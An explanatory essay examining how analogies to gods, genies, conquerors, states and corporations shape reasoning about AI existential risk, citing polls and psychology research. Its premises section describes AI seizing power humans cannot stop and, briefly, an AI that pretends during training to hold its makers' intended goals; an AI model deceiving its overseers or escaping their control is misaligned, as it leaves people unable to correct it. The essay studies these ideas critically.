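# Political and religious analogies in reasoning about AI existential risk

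## The risk claim and the comparisons people make

People who try to judge whether advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity often compare it with something familiar, such as a state, a corporation, a conqueror, a god or a coming apocalypse. This danger is called an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI has never caused such a disaster, so people have no past cases to count and reason by analogy instead. Their conclusions depend partly on which analogy they choose.

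One short argument for AI risk, told in religious terms, is that a mind is coming that will exceed ours as ours exceeds an insect's. Nobody knows the day. Nobody will be able to resist it, and whether it treats us with mercy depends on what we do before it arrives. Most people carry on as though nothing were about to happen, so the few who understand must prepare and warn the rest.

The risk claim can also be put in commercial terms. A few founders set up a new kind of company that works day and night and learns faster than its rivals. They tell it to maximise a number that leaves out most of what everyone else cares about. Money, contracts and allies in government help with any target, so the company collects them. By the time people notice that its success is harming them, it is too rich and too useful to shut down.

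The analogies to a coming god and to a company make the same argument, that something more capable than people pursues an end they do not share and ends up deciding what happens to them. But they raise different questions. People who hear about a god will probably want to know who the prophets are, what they gain from being believed, and how many such arrivals have been announced before. People who hear about a company will ask who wrote its charter, what the law allows and who competes with it. They may also ask why ordinary companies have not already wiped out humanity. That question appears among the objections in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a research group's catalogue of arguments on both sides. Switching off a god sounds absurd, while switching off a company sounds like a job for a regulator. Neither analogy leads people to ask how engineers give an AI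 system its goals, although much of the dispute depends on the answer.

### The claim in plain premises

The claim can do without the god and the company. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets it out in three steps before looking for holes in it, and AI Impacts gives a similar version in four. Spelled out a little further, it goes like this:

1. People will build *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.
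2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods, on their own initiative.
3. Those goals will suffer from *misalignment*, a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or humanity would want.
4. The systems will gain so much power that people can no longer stop or correct them.
5. What the systems then do will kill everyone, or leave humanity for good with a small part of the future it could have had.

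The first premise is more plausible than it used to be. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. The article's subtitle also uses an analogy, asking whether the proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The premise is still a forecast, because proving theorems is one kind of thinking and superintelligence covers nearly all kinds.

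What the second premise claims depends on what "goal" means. In a sense, even a thermostat has a goal. At the other extreme is what Grace calls a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action scores best on a single measure of outcomes. Such a system has a reason to seek control of almost everything, because almost any resource could raise the score a little. Grace argues that useful AI may fall somewhere between the two. An AI could try to make Walmart profitable, plan ahead and forecast the market without ever seeking to run the world. If most systems turn out that way, the second premise is true in a sense too weak to support the fourth.

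Something similar applies to the third. People value different things, and probably still would after long reflection, so an AI's values can't be required to match human values perfectly. Grace asks instead how far an AI's values would be from human ones, and how far is too far. Nobody knows the answer to the second question. Grace is fairly hopeful about the first, because AI trained on pictures of faces gets faces very nearly right. But Grace concedes a worrying exception in the same post. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its makers intended, and its values could then be any distance from human ones.

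AI Impacts objects that power comes in many forms and that an advantage in competence may not beat all the others. The fourth premise could also come true in two ways. AI might take control rapidly, perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement, or it might gradually come to hold most of the world's resources. The *Singularity*, a predicted point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow, belongs to the rapid route. It is the part of the story that sounds most like prophecy, but the risk claim doesn't depend on it, because the gradual route would still be possible if the Singularity never happened.

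The AI Impacts catalogue also includes the argument that AI will speed up the invention of other catastrophic technologies and put them within more people's reach. This could lead to disaster even if the AI is not misaligned and does exactly what its users want. Across all these routes, the median member of the groups best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasters, often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4% and 5%. AI Impacts adds that, to its knowledge, none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

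### How worried people are

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A week later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) described a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

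These figures measure *risk perception*, which is how likely, severe and controllable people judge a danger to be, rather than its actual size. They are not estimates of probability, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two could both reasonably answer "very concerned". The polls did not ask the public for a probability, though the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger, whom Reuters cites, has given one of more than 10% within the next decade.

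The figures also don't show that people accept the five premises. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The larger group is more worried about misuse, which doesn't require an AI to have misaligned goals.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Both groups saw the same technology improve, so the improvement alone cannot explain why only liberals became more concerned. The difference presumably has something to do with what people hear about AI, from whom, and in what terms.

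### Source and target

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who responded to the AP-NORC poll, was mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. But he also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that "people relate to that" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

The film is the *source* of this comparison, the familiar thing a person reasons from. AI is the *target*, the unfamiliar thing the person reasons about. The person matches the film's robots with future AI systems, its humans with us, and its war with whatever may be coming. They then apply to AI something that is clear in the film but unsettled for AI, in this case that the machines turn on the people who made them.

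The comparison also carries over other assumptions that people may not notice. The film's robots have metal bodies and want humans dead, but the five premises require neither. An AI with no feelings about people could be just as lethal if it wanted the land and electricity for something else. The film also gives its humans a resistance with a fighting chance, which the fourth premise rules out, so the comparison understates the danger even as it overstates the machines' malice.

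A comparison can also work by *framing*, which means presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out and guide judgement. The standard example is a set of experiments that *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts, in which researchers described crime to some people as a virus infecting their city and to others as a beast preying on it. Those who read about a virus leaned more towards rehabilitation and less towards punishment. People treat infections and hunt beasts, and the readers seem to have applied the same responses to crime without anyone arguing that they should.

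### Four families of comparison

Most people don't usually describe AI in political or religious terms. Cheng and colleagues asked a large American sample to complete the phrase "AI is like" and sorted 11,790 usable answers into 20 main types, including tools, libraries, friends and thieves. Only about 1% of the answers likened AI to a god. Political and religious comparisons become more prominent when the subject is human survival, and there they fall roughly into four groups.

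*Organisations* are the most sober comparison. A company or a government can already do things no single person can and pursue aims that none of its members would choose, and people have long experience of restraining it. Grace used the record of corporations as a reason to doubt the risk argument. The forum post *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* answers that the governments of the United States and China are far larger and more powerful than any company, and so are a better parallel to the most powerful AI. The choice of organisation matters because someone who starts from a retail chain will think about markets and lawsuits, while someone who starts from a great power is more likely to think about armies.

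Analogies to *rulers and conquerors* compare AI to an opponent who wants what others have and takes power from them, either as a conqueror from outside or as a usurper from within. Theusch's robots belong in this group. The history is mixed, although people often assume that these analogies are grounds for despair. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually won independence.

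*Gods and demons* are also agents, but without the usual limits. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Moynihan finds a close parallel in late medieval theology. Islamic and Christian scholars worried about a God whose power no rule of reason or morality could limit. They distinguished what God actually does from the far wider range of things God could do, and Moynihan compares this with the distinction between an aligned and an unaligned superintelligence. The demon analogy adds a human culprit, who summons a power for private ends and then cannot send it back.

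*The end of the world* is an event, unlike a company, a king or a god. People who make this comparison are claiming that the present order is nearly over, that the break will be total, and perhaps that something better will follow. Moynihan warns against conflating this with extinction. An apocalypse in the religious sense completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction leaves a physical universe with nobody in it to care about morality. People also combine these comparisons, as in the religious version of the argument above, which took its agent from the comparison to a god and its timing from the comparison to the end of the world.

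Some well-known comparisons fit none of the four. For example, the "second species" argument, that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals, draws on evolution.

### Three questions about any comparison

Suppose someone says that superintelligence sounds like the God of the Old Testament. One can ask why they thought of the comparison, whether superintelligence would resemble that God, and how the comparison affects the judgement of people who hear it. Each question needs different evidence. Historians and psychologists can help explain why people think of the comparison. Checking whether it fits requires looking at AI, at the Old Testament's account of God, and at whether they share the features that matter. Experiments and surveys can measure its effect on judgement.

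People in these disputes often treat the answer to one question as though it settled another. *The AI Messiah* moves from the resemblance to messianic belief towards doubt about the risk itself, and it is a serious question whether that inference is sound. Moynihan thinks Christian habits of thought run through the debate, but he treats them as a reason to watch for distortion and still holds that AI may present extreme and existential risks. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a comparison's appeal as evidence of the risk. That people "relate to" killer robots explains why the film is useful to a speaker, but it isn't evidence about AI.

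Judging whether a comparison fits is also harder than it looks, because modest comparisons can mislead as well as lurid ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people attribute human qualities to AI, reports the complaint that phrases like "alien intelligence" can mislead the public and even scientists. It also reports an objection to the more modest comparison with a library, which is that a language model reorganises information and produces new combinations, while library shelves do not.

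In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, comparing AI to a god was among the strongest predictors of trust in AI and willingness to use it, and "thief" was the comparison that predicted distrust. Presumably many of the respondents who compared AI to a god had a helpful, all-knowing god in mind, not a wrathful one. They may also have trusted AI already and picked a flattering word for it. The survey collected the metaphor and the attitude on the same occasion, so its data can't show which came first.

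## How people picture a powerful agent they have never met

Nobody has met a superintelligence, so people have to picture one by analogy with agents they already know. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of this kind of reasoning, although they developed it by studying how people understand things like atoms, batteries and heat. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, divides the process into three stages. People first remember a source, then match it to the target and carry conclusions over. Finally, they may check whether the conclusions are true, but they can skip this stage.

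### What comes to mind

People are not very good at recalling the most useful comparison. They tend to remember cases that look like the one in front of them and to miss cases that work the same way but look different. In an experiment that Gentner describes, Trench and Minervino gave people a situation and asked them to think of a persuasive analogy for it. Each situation shared its underlying plot with a popular film that the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. The film was used by 70% of participants when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but by only 30% when the surface details were different. Experts are better at recalling cases that work the same way, at least within their own field.

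An AI that talks, has no visible body and seems to know everything looks a lot like a god or a genie, and one with a metal body looks like the Terminator. Neither looks much like a corporation, with its offices, staff and share price, even if a powerful AI would behave like one. This may be why the 20 common types of metaphor that Cheng and colleagues found include a god, a genie and characters from folklore, but no company or government. Another explanation is that the respondents were describing the AI they knew, and a chatbot that helps with emails gives people little reason to think of a government.

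### One mapping in full

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed rules for the matching stage that depend on the difference between attributes and relations. An *attribute*, such as the sun's yellowness, describes a single thing, while a *relation*, such as a planet's orbit around the sun, connects things. Relations can also connect other relations, as when the sun's pull on the planet *causes* the planet to orbit it. On this theory, people who hear an analogy pair up the objects, discard most of the attributes and try to keep the relations. They favour relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, which Gentner calls the *systematicity principle*.

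Gentner's main example compares a hydrogen atom with the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet, but people don't infer that the nucleus is yellow. They carry over "more massive than" but not "hotter than", although both are relations between the sun and a planet. The difference comes from the physics of orbits, which involves mass but not temperature. The force between sun and planet is F = Gmm′/R², where m and m′ are their masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. Each body's acceleration is F divided by its mass, so the light planet moves a lot and the heavy sun hardly moves. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the force, F = kqq′/R², but the light electron still moves much more than the nucleus. Gentner argues that people don't need to know these equations, because even a vague sense that force, mass and motion belong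 together is often enough.

The same rules apply to comparisons with AI. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, about 4% of respondents compared AI to a genie or a similar figure, such as a wizard or a fortune teller. In the usual story, someone lets a genie out of a bottle and makes a wish, the genie grants exactly what the person asked for, and the person regrets it. If we apply the story to superintelligence, the genie corresponds to the AI, the wisher to whoever gives the AI its goal, the wish to the goal as stated, and the bottle to whatever keeps the AI contained. The smoke and the genie's great age drop out. These relations remain:

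1. The genie is far more powerful than the wisher.
2. The wish leaves out part of what the wisher wants.
3. The genie carries out the wish as worded.
4. Together, these facts cause an outcome that the wisher hates and can't undo.

The causal link connects the earlier elements of the story and depends on all of them. A weak genie couldn't do much damage, a complete wish would be safe to grant, and a genie that did what the wisher meant would cause no trouble. By the systematicity principle, people should find this link the most natural part to carry over, and it resembles part of the case for AI risk.

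People who picture an AI as a genie also carry over other parts of the story. Gentner calls such additions *candidate inferences* because they are only proposals about the target, in this case AI. The genie often understands what the wisher meant, so people may expect an AI to twist its instructions on purpose. Because the genie has to obey the words of the wish, more careful wording looks like the solution. In some versions, someone tricks the genie back into the bottle, which suggests that people can undo a mistake with AI.

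The genie story's lesson about wording wishes carefully fits modern AI badly. Users do give AI systems instructions in words, but a system's underlying goals, if it has any, come from training. Grace worried that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals. Such a system isn't granting anyone's wish, even literally, so better wording wouldn't help. The genie's return to the bottle also contradicts the premise that people could no longer stop the system. The genie is still a decent analogy for the danger of giving great power to something with an incomplete goal.

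Gentner lists some checks that would catch errors like these. The match has to be consistent, the conclusions mustn't contradict what people know about the target, and sometimes they also have to be relevant to a goal. People know very little about superintelligence, so the second check rules out few conclusions. Physicists could test by experiment whether electrons really circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, but nobody can run such tests on an agent that doesn't exist yet.

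### Conclusions people don't notice drawing

People may not realise that a conclusion came from an analogy and needs checking. In four experiments reported in *Representational Change and Analogy*, Blanchette and Dunbar had participants read a description of one thing and then of something similar. A later recognition test mixed sentences from the original description with new ones, some of which stated conclusions suggested by the analogy. Participants who had read the analogy wrongly remembered those conclusions as part of the original description.

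Disliking an analogy doesn't seem to protect people from absorbing its conclusions. *Resistance is Futile* (Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen, 2005) used an analogy between gay people and left-handers. Participants with more positive attitudes to gay people thought the analogy was sounder, but their prior attitudes did not affect whether its conclusions entered their memory. Day and Gentner (2007) found that people used one example to understand a later one with the same structure and reported being unaware of doing so. Reading speeds suggested that they made the connection while reading, before any memory test.

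These experiments weren't about AI, and a false memory of a sentence is very different from a settled belief about human extinction. Still, they make it plausible that someone who hears the genie story and rejects it as silly could later remember reading that AI systems twist their instructions on purpose.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

The genie, the god and the Terminator all have minds with intentions, unlike a library or a calculator. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, found that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict what something will do, and when they want company. Psychologists call the second condition *effectance motivation* and the third *sociality motivation*.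 *Making meaning by seeing human* describes effectance motivation as a desire for control, predictability and understanding.

A chatbot can meet all these conditions. It writes like a person, it sometimes surprises its users, and it is available when they are lonely. Few people hope to befriend a superintelligence, but they have strong reasons to want to predict what it would do. Since nobody has seen one, knowledge about humans may be the easiest knowledge to apply. On this theory, we should expect people to give a superintelligence human motives such as ambition or resentment when they know least about how it works.

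Fluent language makes the tendency stronger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* introduces the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike language, much as people see a face in a cloud. People may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. The review adds that this doesn't make every such judgement wrong. Whether an AI system has goals or understanding depends on how the system works, not on an observer's habit of seeing minds.

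*Mind perception* is the judgement of how far another being can act and plan (*agency*) and feel (*experience*). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) traces this division to a survey by Gray and colleagues that asked about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. Respondents rated the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience about the same as a dead person's. The case for AI risk requires only agency, so doubts about whether a machine can suffer or hate don't weaken it.

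### Why gods come into it

Gervais (2013), in *Perceiving Minds and Gods*, argues that people can imagine gods because they can perceive minds. Gods vary widely between cultures, but people nearly always think of them as agents with intentions and a more or less human mental life. On Gervais's account, the ability to perceive minds developed for dealing with other people, and ideas of gods are a by-product. One piece of evidence is that people react similarly to reminders of gods and to signs that somebody is watching them, such as an audience or a video camera.

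*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts the psychologist Justin Barrett's evolutionary explanation for why people might see agents too readily. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal, so a mind that erred towards seeing agents would have had an advantage even though it was often wrong. This is one of several theories, and researchers still disagree about why belief in supernatural agents is so widespread.

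If people use the same ability to picture gods and AI, whose inner workings they can't see, it would be unsurprising for their ideas of the two to be similar. The resemblance could arise without anyone comparing them. In Gentner's theory, by contrast, someone remembers a god and then carries conclusions over to AI. The two explanations can both be right, but finding a resemblance isn't enough to tell which process produced it.

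### Do people connect gods with machines?

Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, ran two small studies of this in France before ChatGPT existed. In Study 1, 76 psychology students with an average age of 19 rated gods, AI, robots, humans and animals, using questions from a scale for measuring attitudes to God. Some questions measured positive attitudes, such as trust in the entity to protect and take care of them, and others measured anger and disappointment.

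Spatola and Urbanska then grouped the entities by how closely the students' attitudes to them were related. AI and robots formed a pair, gods joined that pair, and humans and animals fell outside this group. The connection between gods and machines was much stronger for negative attitudes (a coefficient of 0.61) than for positive ones (0.17). Students who were more disappointed or angry with gods tended to feel the same way about machines, but trust in a god was only weakly related to trust in an AI.

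The scale was built to measure attitudes toward God, as Spatola and Urbanska acknowledge, and its questions about protection and disappointment leave out most of what people think about machines. If the students had been asked about price, speed and usefulness, they might have rated machines very differently from gods. Even a strong correlation between attitudes toward machines and gods doesn't show that people have similar ideas of them.

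Study 2 tried to avoid this problem by measuring reaction times. Forty-nine people had to decide as quickly as they could whether a string of letters was a real word. Twelve of the strings were religious words, such as "sanctuary", twelve were neutral words, such as "silhouette", and 24 were not words. Before each string, they saw a cue that referred to divine, artificial or natural entities, or to nothing relevant. People generally recognise a word faster after a cue with a related meaning, so a faster response to religious words after "artificial" cues would suggest that people associate machines with religion.

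| Cue | Religious words | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine | 603 ms | 662 ms | 59 ms |
| Artificial | 593 ms | 652 ms | 59 ms |
| Natural | 645 ms | 653 ms | 8 ms |
| Control | 660 ms | 662 ms | 2 ms |

The artificial cues gave religious words the same advantage as the divine cues did, and the other cues made almost no difference.

The statistics behind this contain an error. For the test of whether the advantage for religious words depended on the cue, Spatola and Urbanska report F(3, 46) = 5.12, p = 0.044 and an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.16. An F of 5.12 would give a p value of about 0.004 and an effect size of about 0.25. The reported p value and effect size both fit an F of about 2.9, so the F is more likely to be the misprint. If so, the result was only just significant. A planned comparison of the divine and artificial cues with the other two gives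 firmer support, with t(48) = −2.96 and p = 0.005, although its reported effect size of 0.04 should be about 0.15. The finding probably isn't the result of a calculation error, but it rests on 49 people, and a larger replication would be more useful than further recalculation.

Spatola and Urbanska also suggest an explanation that isn't specific to gods. People may sort the world into things that are "like me" and "not like me", and gods and machines may both be far enough from human to fall into the second category. This explains the attitudes in Study 1 quite well but accounts less well for the reaction times, because it isn't obvious why a general sense of "not like me" should help anyone recognise the word "sanctuary". A cue for something else that is neither human nor natural, such as a company, would have helped to separate the explanations.

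Even if the association is real, the participants didn't come up with it on their own. The experimenters chose both the cues and the religious words, and each cue stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second, long enough to read. The study can provide evidence that "robot" and "sanctuary" are closer in people's minds than "animal" and "sanctuary", but not that people who think about robots go on to think about God.

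### AI and the laws of nature

Gods can do things that the laws of nature forbid, and people may think of AI in the same way. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) have some evidence on whether they do in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, though they mainly argue that automation makes people less religious by solving problems that people used to take to gods. Across 68 countries, they found that religion declined by about 3% per decade where industrial robots were common and hardly changed where robots were rare. Because this is a correlation between countries, they also ran an experiment, Study 5.

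About 1,400 people took part (1,371 according to the methods section). Half read about three advances in AI: ChatGPT, AI-generated X-rays and internet-connected devices in farming. The other half read about three scientific topics: a brain area involved in sign language, a link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. Participants rated how much each was an example of "discovering" or "applying" laws of nature on a seven-point scale. The AI advances scored 1.56 points lower than the scientific topics. People who read about AI also reported less religious conviction, by 0.71 points overall and by 1.05 points among religious participants.

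Jackson and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. They admit that being associated with these laws isn't the same as being constrained by them. ChatGPT could score lower than photosynthesis simply because it is a product rather than a natural process. A dishwasher would presumably also score badly as an example of discovering laws of nature, though nobody thinks dishwashers operate outside those laws. Comparing AI with another impressive technology would have been more informative than comparing it with science.

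The drop in religious conviction doesn't settle whether people see AI as divine either, since a medicine could make prayers for healing feel less urgent without seeming divine. In a smaller study, Jackson and colleagues found that 76 business executives left a day-long seminar on AI more convinced that automation lets humans "break" the laws of nature and gives them "superhuman" abilities. This is closer to religious language, but it describes humans, not AI, as having godlike powers.

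### What people say when nobody suggests a god

The survey by Cheng and colleagues is better evidence of what people think unprompted, because respondents could compare AI to anything they liked. Only 141 people, about 1%, chose a god, including one who explained that AI "knows everything". Adding the genie and folklore groups brings the total to 717, or about 6%. Tools and brains each accounted for about 10% of answers, and search engines for 9%.

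The survey's wording probably reduced the number of people who compared AI to a god. It asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, which invites people to think about mechanisms. A question about how powerful AI might become could have drawn more comparisons to gods and fewer to calculators. The share of people who compared AI to a god rose between May 2023 and August 2024, but so did comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants. Across all the metaphors, AI came to seem warmer and slightly less competent, which suggests growing familiarity more than growing awe.

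People who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more, but metaphors in general explained rather little of the variation in trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and how much people used AI accounted for 12% of it. Adding all 20 types of metaphor explained another 3%, and adding how warm, competent and humanlike each person's metaphor made AI sound explained 6% more.

People rate AI minds even lower. Ladak and colleagues showed 975 Americans a selection from 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, and asked how much each could plan and control itself (agency) and feel pleasure or pain (experience). On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency, far below a corporation, while an adult human scored 94. The highest-scoring AI was Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy and can negotiate and deceive. For experience, the AI systems scored between 5 and 17,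 and ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock.

The list included no god, so the study can't show how far AI falls short of one. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people gave Google a level of agency matched only by Christians' perceptions of God. The systems people rated were also weaker than today's. In another study that Ladak and colleagues describe, people gave ChatGPT higher scores for both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three prompts, so these judgements can change quickly.

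There is little evidence so far that most people think of today's AI as a god unless somebody suggests it. They can connect the two when a researcher offers the comparison, but experiments that first prompt people to think about God can't show what they would have thought otherwise. These studies all asked about AI in general or about particular systems, so their findings may not apply to superintelligence. Someone who compares ChatGPT to a calculator might still compare a machine that could outthink all of humanity to a god.

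## States and corporations as models of a superhuman agent

States and corporations seldom come to mind when people think about AI, but they have an advantage over gods and genies as analogies for it, because they exist, people have lived with them for centuries, and anyone can look up what they did.

### Hobbes's artificial man

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as a machine in *Leviathan* (1651), published during the English Civil War. He reasoned that life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part within. A watch moves itself by springs and wheels, so it has a kind of artificial life, and a heart is much like a spring. He argued that people can go further and imitate nature's best work, human beings. The state, he wrote, is "but an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength" than a natural one, and people made it for their own protection.

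Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, builds on this passage to argue that we already live with powerful artificial agents, namely states and corporations. In Runciman's reading, Hobbes's state is a machine that can act on a scale no person can, an advantage Runciman calls "superagency" as opposed to superintelligence. The machine had to work even with a fool in charge. Runciman doesn't consider it an AI, since Hobbes never claimed that the state could think and believed that groups tended to be stupider than their members. It isn't really a robot either, because nobody can touch it.

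In the usual case for AI risk, an AI's power comes from its intelligence. If Hobbes was right, however, something can become far more powerful than any person without being any smarter, so a dangerous AI might not need to be superintelligent. But we can't then learn much from the history of states about what superior intelligence would add.

Runciman uses the term "First Singularity" for the change that modern states and corporations brought about. These institutions spread because people could copy the same design in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. Over the past two centuries economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled. States and corporations also acquired the means to kill everyone, by war or by ruining the environment. In Runciman's darkest scenario, they cooperate with AI without considering human beings.

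The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) reaches a similar view of corporations in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. The paper uses a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation meets this definition, and it also has goals and plans how to achieve them. Kuipers argues that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, and gives as proof Apple's removal of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent.

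Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was "very small" and worried instead about corporations, which have no consciousness and so can't feel shame or guilt. In the dystopian version of this argument, humans face subjugation rather than extinction, as chickens and dairy cows do. Kuipers did not think this outcome was inevitable.

The science fiction writer Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, used the same comparison to explain why technology executives fear AI. Elon Musk had described an AI that starts by picking strawberries and ends up covering the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave this way when they pursue growth and ignore everything else. He wrote that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017).

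### Where the two match

The comparison looks strong or weak depending on which features one picks.

| Feature | States and corporations | Superintelligence, as the risk argument describes it | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Profit, growth or security, pursued unevenly | Whatever goals training produced, perhaps pursued consistently | Partial |
| Lifespan | No fixed limit, but many die young | No fixed limit, and copies are possible | Fairly close |
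| Skill | Superhuman at work that many people can share out | Superhuman at nearly every kind of thinking | Partial |
| Speed | No faster than their members at step-by-step thought | Possibly far faster than people | Poor |
| Self-improvement | Can hire and reorganise, but can't redesign brains | Could rewrite its own algorithms | Poor |
| Human members | Need people at every level | Might need none | Poor |
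| Outside checks | Rivals, courts, governments, public opinion | The same at first, but perhaps not for long | Uncertain |

The comparison is usually about goals. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), gives the example of Facebook, which "knows" that people value offline friendships because its employees know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects that a superintelligence would similarly understand what people value without caring about it. States can also adopt a bad measure. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), mentions the "body count" metrics of the Vietnam War.

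Still, a corporation doesn't purely maximise profit. American courts have sometimes told companies to put shareholders first, as a Michigan court told Henry Ford's company in 1919. But Kuipers concludes from later cases that directors may also consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. A company's goals are therefore partly open to argument, and the law can change them.

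Corporations resemble a superhuman agent in lifespan more closely than it first appears. Kuipers calls them "potentially immortal" and argues that competition gives the survivors a drive to survive, which a robot may or may not have. A blog post, *The singularity already happened*, objects, without giving figures, that most corporations die younger than the average person, perhaps too young to carry out a long-term plan to destroy humanity. But a short-lived agent can still be dangerous if it can do the damage quickly.

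### Two opposite conclusions

People who accept the comparison tend to split over what it shows, mostly along political lines.

People who think well of markets often find the analogy between corporations and superhuman AI reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage but also been a great force for good. It argues that superintelligent machines would be expensive to run, so they would have to earn money by selling people things they want within the rules of capitalism. AI Impacts lists a more careful version among its counterarguments. Companies are more competent than any individual, yet people avoid being overpowered by them, partly by switching to competitors. People could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users.

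The Edge essay says that intelligent machines would be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while", and the disagreement is about what happens after that. A company needs customers because it needs money to pay for work that people do. If machines could do all the work, they might no longer need human customers. The essay is much more pessimistic about governments, which make their own laws and compete by force. It warns that things could go very badly once Hobbes's Leviathan gets a superintelligent brain.

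Critics of capitalism tend to conclude that corporations are the real danger. Chiang is among these critics, but at the end of the essay he asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, not to abandon it. Users of a web forum quoted this closing passage in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017).

Alexander accepts that corporations and superintelligence would resemble each other, since both pursue a target and ignore most of what humans value, but he doesn't see how this counts against AI risk. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argues, and nobody concludes that such plants are impossible. He also rejects the suggestion that executives are projecting their own ruthlessness onto machines, because the worry about AI came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and executives took it up later. He adds that Hollywood celebrities campaign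 about global warming, and their private misconduct is not evidence about the climate.

I think Alexander is right that "AI is not dangerous" doesn't follow from "AI sounds like capitalism". But his objection doesn't answer Chiang's complaint about capitalism, as several of Alexander's readers pointed out. They also noticed that Chiang makes one argument about AI itself, that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician lost in abstract theorems. A reader replied that even the mathematician would have a use for the atoms in your body. This reply relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all find power, resources and survival useful.

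The split suggests that the analogy alone supports few conclusions about AI. Someone who thinks corporations are mostly beneficial carries that judgement over to AI, and so does someone who thinks they are ruining the world. A less partisan use is to ask how people have restrained corporations and whether the same methods would work on AI. Runciman takes this approach, according to Smith's *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of *The Handover*. On Smith's reading, states and corporations are our best means of restraining AI, although they currently use it in ways that undermine our freedom.

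### The Arbital reply

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated article on a reference site about AI alignment, is the most detailed criticism of the comparison. It examines which of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous corporations also have.

Arbital's comparison begins with skill. Corporations far outperform individuals at work that divides well among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a much better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. Corporations gain little from their size when the work doesn't divide. If a company as large as Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have picked its best player, but it would have played little better than that player and would have lost to the world champion. Arbital also cites the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team drawn from the whole world.

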